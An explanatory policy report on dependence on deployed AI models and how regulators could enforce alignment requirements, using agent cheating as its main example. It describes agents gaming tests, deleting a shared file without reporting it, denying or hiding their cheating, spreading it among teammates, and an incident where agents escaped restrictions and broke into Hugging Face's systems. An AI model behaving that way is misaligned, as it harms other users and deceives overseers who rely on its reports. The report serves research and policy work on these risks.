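No government has yet withdrawn an AI model that banks or hospitals had relied on for years, so researchers have studied dependence on a smaller scale, by examining outages, asking volunteers to work without chatbots, and comparing doctors' work before and after AI arrived. Many of these studies measure use, meaning how often people turn to a tool, more than dependence, meaning how much they would lose without it and for how long. A programmer who sends a chatbot a hundred questions a day may lose almost nothing by switching to another one, while a hospital that uses a model once per patient may be unable to discharge anyone without it.

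The result also depends on which models people lose access to. Someone who loses ChatGPT can open Gemini, so an outage at one company shows how much people depend on that company's product. Researchers could measure dependence on AI itself only if people lost access to every model at once.

### Outages and the stock market

Outages are useful natural experiments because users do not choose when they happen. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used them to test whether investors relied on ChatGPT. Chong's account for their university, *Generative AI and the stock market*, describes eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%, but only after an outage had lasted about 30 minutes. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest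 information, not to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, comparing each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During the outages, trading by individual investors fell by 5.6%, prices became about 9% less volatile, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed slightly. The paper concludes that ChatGPT had been pushing individuals towards similar trades, some of them overreactions.

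A fall in activity therefore doesn't mean that anyone was worse off. An investor who postpones a trade for two hours may lose nothing, and one who abandons a bad trade gains. Cheng and colleagues take a more favourable view of ChatGPT, finding that it makes share prices more informative in the long run. Neither study shows that investors needed ChatGPT, only that they used it. The study behind the 5.6% figure had no data on individual accounts, so it could not detect people switching to other chatbots. If many did, the figure understates how much investors used AI.

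Complaints about outages are a poorer guide to dependence. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the fault-reporting website Downdetector received roughly 68,000 reports about ChatGPT on 2 December 2025, a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of weekly users. Reports about Claude nearly tripled between February and March 2026, when its use was growing quickly. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a preprint on Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, describes emotional attachment as well as practical reliance, but people who post about an outage are probably not typical users.

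### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT lasted much longer than any of these outages. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect on programmers' output in the first four working days. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered the whole ban and the four weeks after it, using data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. It estimated that the ban reduced Italian programmers' output by 6.4%. Output returned to normal once ChatGPT was back.

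The newest quarter of users accounted for much of the loss. Their output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, while more experienced programmers showed no significant change. Kreitmeir and Raschky, however, had found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT.

Bonabi and colleagues found a similar overall fall in the first week alone, so the longer period does not explain the disagreement. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a programmer produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much programmers produced. The two teams also defined inexperience differently and compared Italy with different countries.

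Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates put output 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4% below its level in the week before the ChatGPT ban. Only the first estimate is clearly distinguishable from zero. The estimated effect neither shrank over time, as it should have if people were adapting to the loss of ChatGPT, nor grew, as it should have if work was piling up.

The teams also disagree about whether Italians could use Claude and Bard instead, since Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, and GitHub Copilot were available. Bonabi and colleagues found little sign that programmers switched to Copilot. Output fell by 5.2% on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on projects in other languages, a difference that could be due to chance.

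The 6.4% figure therefore dates from a time when few substitutes were available. Programmers have many more now, but they also use AI for much more of their work.

### Reluctance to work without AI

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked heavy users in South Korea to give up all language models for four working days. The ten participants whose diaries were analysed postponed some tasks, dropped others and did others to a lower standard. One stopped polishing emails written in English. Several underestimated how long work would take without AI. But participants also reported understanding their work better, and two found colleagues more helpful than chatbots.

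The researchers chose these ten people because they were dependent, so the study shows what dependence can look like but not how common it is. It may also have missed the hardest cases, since one student said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found the same reluctance by accident while running an experiment. It paid experienced programmers to list tasks, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks off their lists for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned without AI.

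Most of these programmers could presumably have done the work without AI, since they had a median of ten years' experience. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made the inconvenience harder to accept. The results therefore reflect unwillingness more than inability, but unwilling users may still campaign against a regulator's order.

### Whether doctors lose skills

If people lose skills while using AI, withdrawing it could leave them worse off than before they adopted it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for polyps (small growths), especially adenomas, which can become cancerous. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen.

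Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced this kind of AI. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5).

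*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the study did not assign doctors or patients at random. Changes in the patients, the season or other trends could therefore explain some of the fall. The study's researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. This surprised them, but it could partly be a statistical effect, since an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

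A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
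| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI, so they lost some help when it was removed, but they did no worse than in the first period.

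Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, their trial is the better guide to what would happen after a regulator withdrew a product.

However, the trial is too small to rule out a modest loss. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period, and ordinary learning over many months could have hidden a decline. The experienced doctors had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. A three-year Japanese study also found no decline in unaided detection, which Sinonquel calls reassuring in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. But Pedersen and colleagues warn that the study's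 length makes it hard to separate the effects of AI and experience.

Short experiments more often find harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for 12 fraction problems then solved fewer problems without it and gave up more often than people who had worked alone throughout. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later worked about 11% more slowly than those who had not. The puzzle solvers chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker to begin with. Both experiments tested people practising a new or simple task, and neither measured how a professional's established skills change over several years.

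### Moving from one model to another

In a survey of 170 active chatbot users reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 17.6% relied on a single chatbot, and the average user had nearly three. This suggests that users could switch easily, but someone who uses one chatbot for code and another for images may not find either a good replacement for the other.

Businesses seem to change models more readily than they change suppliers. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 66% of those building products on AI models had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier within a year, while 11% had changed supplier. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found in usage data that a new version of Claude Sonnet mainly replaced the previous version. Customers may stay with a supplier because they are locked in or because they are satisfied. But the upgrades show that many businesses can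 switch to a new model from their existing supplier, which is how they would usually receive a model changed to satisfy a regulator.

Software can automatically redirect requests to another model when one supplier fails. However, *ContinuityBench* (2026) notes that existing tools send the new model only the latest request, so it loses the earlier conversation. Even with the full conversation, a different model may behave differently. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested nine models by having one take over from another for the final reply. Of the 72 possible switches, 16 significantly changed the results on a test of reading comprehension and 18 on a test of following instructions. Chance alone would produce about four on each test. After a Claude outage in June 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks advised businesses to test every model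 they might switch to.

These technical studies measure particular obstacles. They do not show how long a bank or a hospital would need to move its work.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

Some users resist a change because they are emotionally attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested that they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

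OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose the model each day. The protests had delayed its retirement by about six months but did not prevent it. During the delay, OpenAI used the complaints to provide a better substitute, making newer models warmer and letting users adjust their tone.

The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of attachment because free users could no longer choose GPT-4o and subscribers had to select it deliberately. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be several hundred thousand people. The protests show that a small share of users can get a company to reverse a decision, at least when doing so is easy.

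This kind of attachment might be especially difficult for a regulator if users liked the same behaviour that made the model hazardous. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. Few people had grown used to the update by then. If it had been in place for a year, some users might have experienced its withdrawal as the loss of a companion. But OpenAI had to worry about losing subscribers, while a regulator could require every provider to make the same change, so users would have less reason to switch.

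### Reliance on a few suppliers

Financial authorities worry that many institutions could depend on the same few companies. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most commonly named AI model providers accounted for 44% of all model providers that firms named, and the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of all cloud providers named. Cloud providers rent out the computers that run AI models and much other software.

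In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that relying on a few AI suppliers could endanger the financial system if firms could not quickly switch to others. Market shares measure how concentrated supply is, but not how hard it would be to switch. Three suppliers with interchangeable products may be easier to replace than ten whose products each need different software. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring these risks and lacked much of the data they needed.

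In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical to the EU's financial sector. When making such decisions, they have to consider how easily financial firms could replace a supplier. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. At least at that time, the supervisors had stronger evidence of dependence on the cloud than on AI models.

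Switching models can also be harder than it appears if they depend on the same cloud. A bank with contracts for two models has little protection against a cloud failure if both run on that cloud. Oh and colleagues give the example of November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services. But dependence on a shared cloud would matter much less for an order to change one model's behaviour, because the cloud would keep running.

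### Investment as a source of dependence

A government may depend on AI companies' spending even if their customers could easily switch. By October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, but also some items unrelated to AI.

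Builders, power companies, lenders and shareholders benefit from the spending and could lose money if AI earned less than expected. Suppose a safety rule would cost AI's users $1 billion and prevent $5 billion of harm, but reduce the value of AI companies and data centres by $20 billion. A government worried about share prices or a recession might reject the rule, even though users could comply easily. Some of the $20 billion might only reflect business moving to other companies, but the investors who lost it would still object.

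In November 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. His comment shows that at least one US official had this concern, but not that the government abandoned any particular rule because of it.

How much an order threatens investment in AI should depend on how many companies it covers. If a regulator withdraws one model and its users move to a rival, those users still need data centres, so investors as a whole may lose little. A rule that made every model less profitable would threaten much more of the investment. This difference could help explain why the US government was willing to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026 despite the investment boom, although the model's short time in use is a simpler explanation. An alignment requirement would normally apply to every provider, but it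 would threaten the investment only if it substantially raised costs or reduced demand.

### Measured and asserted dependence

Researchers have measured the effects of short interruptions in access to AI better than they have measured lost skills or personal attachment. Their estimates for investors and programmers range from no overall effect to about 10%, but these come mostly from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were common. The evidence on lost skills is more direct but conflicting, and the strongest studies cover only one medical task. The case of GPT-4o shows that some people become personally attached to a model, but not how many.

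Claims about whole economies have much less support. Authorities know roughly how concentrated the suppliers are and how much companies plan to spend, but not how quickly firms could switch or whether investment has stopped a government from acting. The evidence is weakest for organisations that have built their work around one model. The closest thing to a measurement is the Pentagon's seven-month replacement of Claude, but the Pentagon is a single customer and published no figures on lost work.

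## What an alignment requirement would ask of widely used models

An alignment requirement would usually disrupt customers less than the Pentagon's removal of Claude did, because the provider could keep its model in service while changing how it behaves. But compliance would be harder to check. A regulator that told a provider to stop its model from deceiving people would have to find out how the model behaves across millions of conversations, whereas the Pentagon only had to find out where Claude was still running.

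Cheating is a useful example because researchers have measured it in many models. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task, cheats when it takes a shortcut that the task does not allow, which researchers often call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up shared storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report doing so. The test comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models perform on the security company's safety tests. Suppose a regulator ordered the provider of a widely used model to stop it from cheating.

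### Six steps to compliance

The table compares each step with the changes to aircraft, telecom networks and bank computers.

| Step | Similar to | Unlike |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the behaviour | Bank risk data: banks and supervisors read the standard differently | Telecom: the FCC could list the equipment to remove |
| Find a test | Bank risk data: supervisors had to judge and rate each bank | Aircraft: an inspector can see a new part and try it |
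| Retrain the model or add safeguards | Aircraft: one manufacturer designs the repair for every unit | Telecom: carriers could buy replacements that already existed |
| Check for side effects | Bank migration: a change can break links that nobody recorded | Aircraft: engineers know what each part is for |
| Release the change | TSB's migration: most customers move at once | Aircraft and telecom: crews have to visit each aircraft or tower |
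| Let dependent firms retest | Telecom: other equipment has to work with the new part | Aircraft: Boeing knows who flies its aircraft, while a provider may not know what customers have built |

The regulator first has to define cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines it as any action that reaches a goal by an unintended shortcut and either breaks the rules or falls outside the scope of the task. This definition works well in a test with written rules, but a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug rarely lists everything it must leave alone. A broad definition could forbid useful initiative, such as looking up a published solution, while a narrow one would miss new ways to cheat.

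Testing is harder still, partly because it takes many runs to rule out rare cheating. If a model completes 300 test runs without cheating, its true cheating rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that handled a million tasks a day would cheat 10,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean runs, assuming the tests resemble real work and the checker catches every cheat. AISI used another AI model as its checker and treats the results as a lower bound, because the checker may miss some cheating.

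Asking the model can't replace such tests. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A provider might train its model to pass the known tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere, a version of the proxy compliance that Burnat and Davidson describe. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

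The provider then has to change the behaviour. The easiest method is to add an instruction against it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tried this on 22 models doing cybersecurity tasks. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest wording, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. Agents also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test.

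A filter can block actions the provider already knows about, as Anthropic's new classifier did for Fable 5. Retraining might remove the tendency behind them. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods strongly affect the behaviour. This suggests that providers can reduce cheating without making their models less capable. But AISI also notes that researchers reported cheating in leading models more than a year ago, so removing it reliably may not be easy.

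A repair can have side effects. An agent trained not to cheat might give up on difficult but legitimate tasks, or ask permission so often that it saves no time. Other safety behaviour can also shift between versions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially fewer requests than their predecessors. This can be an improvement if the old model was refusing harmless requests, but the provider has to check by repeating its earlier safety tests as well as the test for cheating.

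Releasing the change is the easiest step for a hosted model. The provider can try it on a small share of requests first and, unlike TSB, can restore the old version if something goes wrong. But outsiders can't easily tell which version they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one described in its safety documents. A regulator with the power to inspect a provider's systems would be better able to tell, but it would have to keep checking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

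Repairs may become less durable if models begin to learn permanently from use. Wilf-Townsend (2025) warns in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that a customer's everyday use could bring back a behaviour the developer had removed. No company had released a general-purpose model of this kind when the article appeared in December 2025.

Finally, firms that have built products on the model have to test them again. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint does this for a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million interactions a month in six regions. Verint compares possible replacement models on whether they answer correctly, when they refuse and how well they keep to the required style. Most of the scoring is automated, and staff check a smaller sample by hand to see how far they can trust the scores. A small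 firm may have no such procedure.

### Why AI may be easier to change

Few AI models stay in service for more than two years, whereas Boeing has sold versions of the 737 since the 1960s and some banks still run programs from the 1970s. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites estimates that a model's typical life has shortened from 18–24 months to 6–12. Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, giving customers 60 to 114 days' notice. OpenAI scheduled six older models to shut down on a single day in October 2026.

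Customers therefore already pay for regular changes. If a regulator allowed a year to comply, many of them would switch to a new model in that time anyway, and an alignment requirement would add little to their costs as long as the new model met it. The phase-out of CFCs kept costs down in the same way, by letting families keep their old refrigerators until they needed new ones.

Customers also usually make only small changes to their own software. Kim studied public GitHub projects that had moved away from retired models and found that the typical project added 14 lines of code. Only 8% of the moves that named a new model went to a different provider, so a provider that makes an unpopular change risks losing few customers.

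One weakness in this argument is that providers choose when to retire a model, and usually wait until a successor is ready. A regulator might discover a dangerous fault when no successor exists, or when the successor has the same fault. The speed of ordinary upgrades would then be a poor guide to how long a repair would take.

### What breaks when a model changes

Even planned replacements catch many developers unprepared. Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the old model had shut down, and only 27% of these late moves came within a month of the shutdown. Some of the projects that moved late were not in active use, so not all of them had stopped working. In a sample of late moves that two reviewers read closely, 40% repaired a broken product and 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure.

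In about 8% of the moves that the reviewers confirmed, the product failed silently. One program for identifying dog breeds, for example, hid the error and answered "Golden Retriever" every time. An alignment repair could cause more silent failures, because the model would keep answering under its old name. Customers would notice at once if all their requests failed, but they may not notice slightly worse answers.

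Longer notice seems to help developers move on time. When Anthropic gave its customers two to four months' notice, 89% of the moves were late. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, a service for building agents, 13% were late. Kim estimates that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late move by 60% to 65%. Other factors also matter. OpenAI gave six months' notice for an early image-reading model, and 97% of the moves were still late. Leaving the Assistants API also required developers to rewrite code instead of just changing a model name, which may have encouraged them to plan.

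The amount of work depends on how a product uses the model:

| Type of product | Typical lines of code added |
|---|---|
| Sends only prompts to the model | 6 |
| Lets the model act through software tools | 63 |
| Connects the model to a searchable store of documents | 155 |
| Uses a version of the model trained further on the customer's data | 693 |

Customers also need time to find out whether a product still works, which lines of code do not measure. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured what customers might find. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each question 50 times. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question if its share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. Across three upgrades and three sets of questions, the newer model did reliably worse on between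 4.4% and 15% of questions, even where the average score improved. On difficult mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 overall but did reliably worse on 6% of the questions.

Xu and Wu chose question sets that these models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the figures probably exaggerate the effect on routine work. But changing models also causes errors in routine work. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a newer Gemini model was better on average at judging search results, yet misjudged 5.7% of those its predecessor had judged correctly. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio had tuned its database search tool to an old version of GPT-4. When it tried two newer models, 2% of its tests failed with one and 2.7% with the other, which was enough to interrupt its software release process.

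A new model version can cause problems by changing the format of its answers, even when their content is fine. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5. The drop almost disappeared when Xu and Wu used looser scoring that ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might notice no change, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds that providers publish release notes but rarely disclose what a new version does worse.

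These studies all compare one model with another, but many alignment repairs would change only part of a model's behaviour. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that minor updates can be more stable than a change of generation. A targeted repair might therefore disrupt customers less, unless they had come to rely on the behaviour it removed. For example, if a firm's agent had been passing its checks by cheating, a repair that stopped the cheating would lower the agent's success rate.

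### An example of retesting 10,000 products

Suppose, using invented figures, that businesses have connected a model to 10,000 products and internal systems, and each one needs 40 hours of testing after a repair. The testing would take 400,000 hours and cost $40 million at $100 an hour. Suppose also that each product that fails needs another 200 hours of work.

The table shows how the total changes with the share that fail, and how many people working 40 hours a week it would take to meet each of two deadlines. The last column assumes that each business tests its own product in the first week, but only 500 specialists are available for repairs, each working on one product at a time.

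| Share that fail | Total hours | People needed for a 10-week deadline | People needed for a 50-week deadline | Weeks needed with 500 specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 |
| 2% | 440,000 | 1,100 | 220 | 6 |
| 10% | 600,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 11 |
| 30% | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 31 |

A business whose product passes needs only one person for one week, even though the total sounds large. The deadline depends much more on the share of products that fail. With 500 specialists, a 10-week deadline is comfortable if 2% fail, slightly too short if 10% fail and far too short if 30% fail. The regulator would have to set the deadline before anyone knew how many would fail. Rural telephone carriers had a similar problem when many of them needed the same tower crews in the same year.

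Real businesses would also differ more than those in the example. A shop might test its chatbot in an afternoon, while a hospital might need months and a formal approval, as military systems did when the Pentagon replaced Claude. The example assumes that every business starts on the first day, which Kim's findings suggest is unlikely.

The example still gives some reason for optimism. Each business tests its own products, so the work grows in proportion to the number of products. In the earlier model of when an order is worth enforcing, growth weakened the government's position only if costs rose faster than the harm avoided. That could happen here if the products exchanged information, so that a failure in one meant businesses had to retest others.

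### Models that anyone can copy

None of this helps much with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because the developer cannot recall the copies. People may also have trained their own versions from the original, and each would need a separate repair.

The problem matters for cheating because some open-weight models cheat often. Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's tests, although two closed models did worse, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

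Many businesses pay a hosting company to run open-weight models for them, and a regulator could still order that company to install the repaired version. Businesses that run their own copies also have a reason to accept a repair that stops a model from cheating, since they receive the bad work. But the copies that matter most belong to people who want the dangerous behaviour, such as criminals using a model to write malicious software, and they would keep the old version however easy it was to change.

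Open weights can make a change less disruptive for law-abiding businesses. A firm with its own copy can test the repaired model for as long as it needs before switching, whereas customers of a hosted model lose the old version when the provider turns it off. But a firm that delays switching keeps the faulty version in use for longer.

### Faults in one model and faults in all of them

If only one model has a fault, its customers can move to another. Switching could greatly reduce cheating, for example. Faisal reports December 2026 results from Gray Swan's test for cheating, which puts agents through 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%. Flash customers who wanted to stay with Google could use Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0%.

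These rates come from test scenarios, so they do not predict how often an agent would cheat in an ordinary office. A customer might also have chosen Flash for its price or speed. But a regulator could order Google to repair or withdraw Flash knowing that much better models were available, and the main burden on customers would be retesting.

Switching would not eliminate the fault, however, because even Astra sometimes cheated. AISI found attempted cheating in every model it tested. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI used difficult cybersecurity tasks and tested older models, so its rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's.

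Whether all models share a fault therefore depends partly on where the regulator sets the limit. If the law allowed cheating in up to 10% of Gray Swan's runs, Astra and Gemini 4 Neon would both pass. With a limit of 1%, Astra would pass but GPT-6.2 Sol, also from OpenAI, would fail at 1.1%. A limit of zero would rule out both OpenAI models and Neon. A strict standard can therefore prevent customers from solving the problem by switching models.

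Replacing a model may also help less when agents work in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the teammate's cheat was accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, and when an AI reviewer rejected it, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A firm that chose a model because it rarely cheated alone might find that it cheated much more in a team.

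If every model has a fault and no safeguard controls it, the regulator can only withdraw the models, at least from the most dangerous uses, or wait for new research. Withdrawal would be far more disruptive than any AI removal so far. Programmers who lost Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8, and the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's competitors, but an order covering every model would leave customers with only older software and their own staff. Waiting would avoid this disruption, but nobody could promise when a fix would arrive, and customers would meanwhile keep building products around the faulty models.

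An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how such a fault can come to light after similar models are already in wide use. During internal security tests, OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attempts to cheat on the tests were a main cause, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public that same month, also took part (Fortune, 2026).

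The agents in the tests had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, so customers' agents might not have done the same. But the incident shows how much easier it is to act before people depend on a model. OpenAI isolated the research model and delayed some training, and its products stayed available because no customer used that model.

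## AI laws for models already in use, and ways to keep change possible

When lawmakers write a new rule for products that many organisations already use, they can apply it to everything, give existing products more time, or exempt them. The EU has done all three in its AI Act, which has taken effect in stages since February 2025.

### How the AI Act treats existing products

Many of the Act's duties depend on when a product first reached the market. The table is based on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, which includes the EU's July 2026 amendments to the transitional rules. "High-risk" is the Act's term for AI whose mistakes could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device.

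| Product | Exempt if on the market before | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video (duty to mark their output as AI-made) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for private organisations | The date the high-risk duties begin | No date, unless the design changes significantly |
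| High-risk systems for public authorities | The date the high-risk duties begin | 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of certain large EU databases, such as those for borders and visas | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

Providers of older general-purpose models got two extra years to adapt them, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. For high-risk systems, the Act's preamble cites legal certainty, time to adapt and the need to avoid disrupting the market, including by letting people keep using the systems they have. EU lawmakers therefore made allowance for dependence on AI before they knew how much there would be.

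They made no such allowance for practices the Act bans outright. The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added a ban on AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and general image generators that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because their providers have not installed adequate safeguards. Providers had a little over four months between the amendment's publication and 2 December, when the ban began to apply.

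This is close to an alignment requirement, since providers have to control what a widely used model will do. It also shows that lawmakers may feel able to do without grandfathering when, as here, the harm is obvious, providers can reduce it with filters, and few law-abiding customers have built anything on the forbidden behaviour. The one concession to technical limits in the amendment's preamble is that the corrective measures a provider must take depend partly on how it released the system, for instance as open source.

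The exemption for high-risk systems is much broader. Suppose a company sells a recruitment program to one employer just before the deadline. According to the preamble, the company can then sell the same program to thousands of other employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change. The 737 remained under older certification rules in a similar way, although the Changed Product Rule at least requires a manufacturer to argue for each exception.

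Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act's original preamble equates it with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its first formal assessment and that either affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. This definition fits exempt products badly because many of them never had a first assessment. Whether it covers routine work is also open to dispute. If the recruitment program runs on a hosted model and the company hosting the model replaces it, the program may rank applicants differently even though its maker has not changed its own code.

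The July amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, and that starting on time would have raised compliance costs. Most of this was a lack of capacity in governments and standards bodies, which would have caused problems even if nobody had been using the systems.

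The postponement will nevertheless increase the number of systems in use that the rules do not cover, because the exemption's cut-off, originally 2 August 2026, is delayed along with the duties. For listed uses, this adds 16 months' worth of new products to the exempt group. A recruitment program first sold in 2027, for example, would have had to comply under the old text, but now it need not do so until its design changes significantly.

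### Why exemptions can prolong what they exempt

Economists use the term vintage-differentiated regulation for rules that are stricter for new products than for old ones. Robert Stavins, an environmental economist, reviewed its effects in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006). The usual argument for it is that building a safeguard into a new product costs less than adding one to an old product. But being exempt from the stricter rules also makes an old product more valuable to its owner, who would lose the exemption by replacing it.

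Suppose an old system is worth 100 a year to a company and a new one would be worth 110. Complying with a rule costs 15 a year for either system. If the rule covers only new systems, the new one is worth 95 after compliance, so the company keeps the old one. If the rule covers both, the old system is worth only 85, so the company replaces it. Exempting old systems therefore keeps a worse and less safe product in use.

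American power plants are the standard example. In 1970 Congress required strict pollution controls at new plants but exempted most existing ones, expecting them to close eventually. A later programme, New Source Review, withdrew the exemption from any plant whose owner made major modifications that increased its pollution. Owners therefore had reason to keep old plants running and to avoid improving them much.

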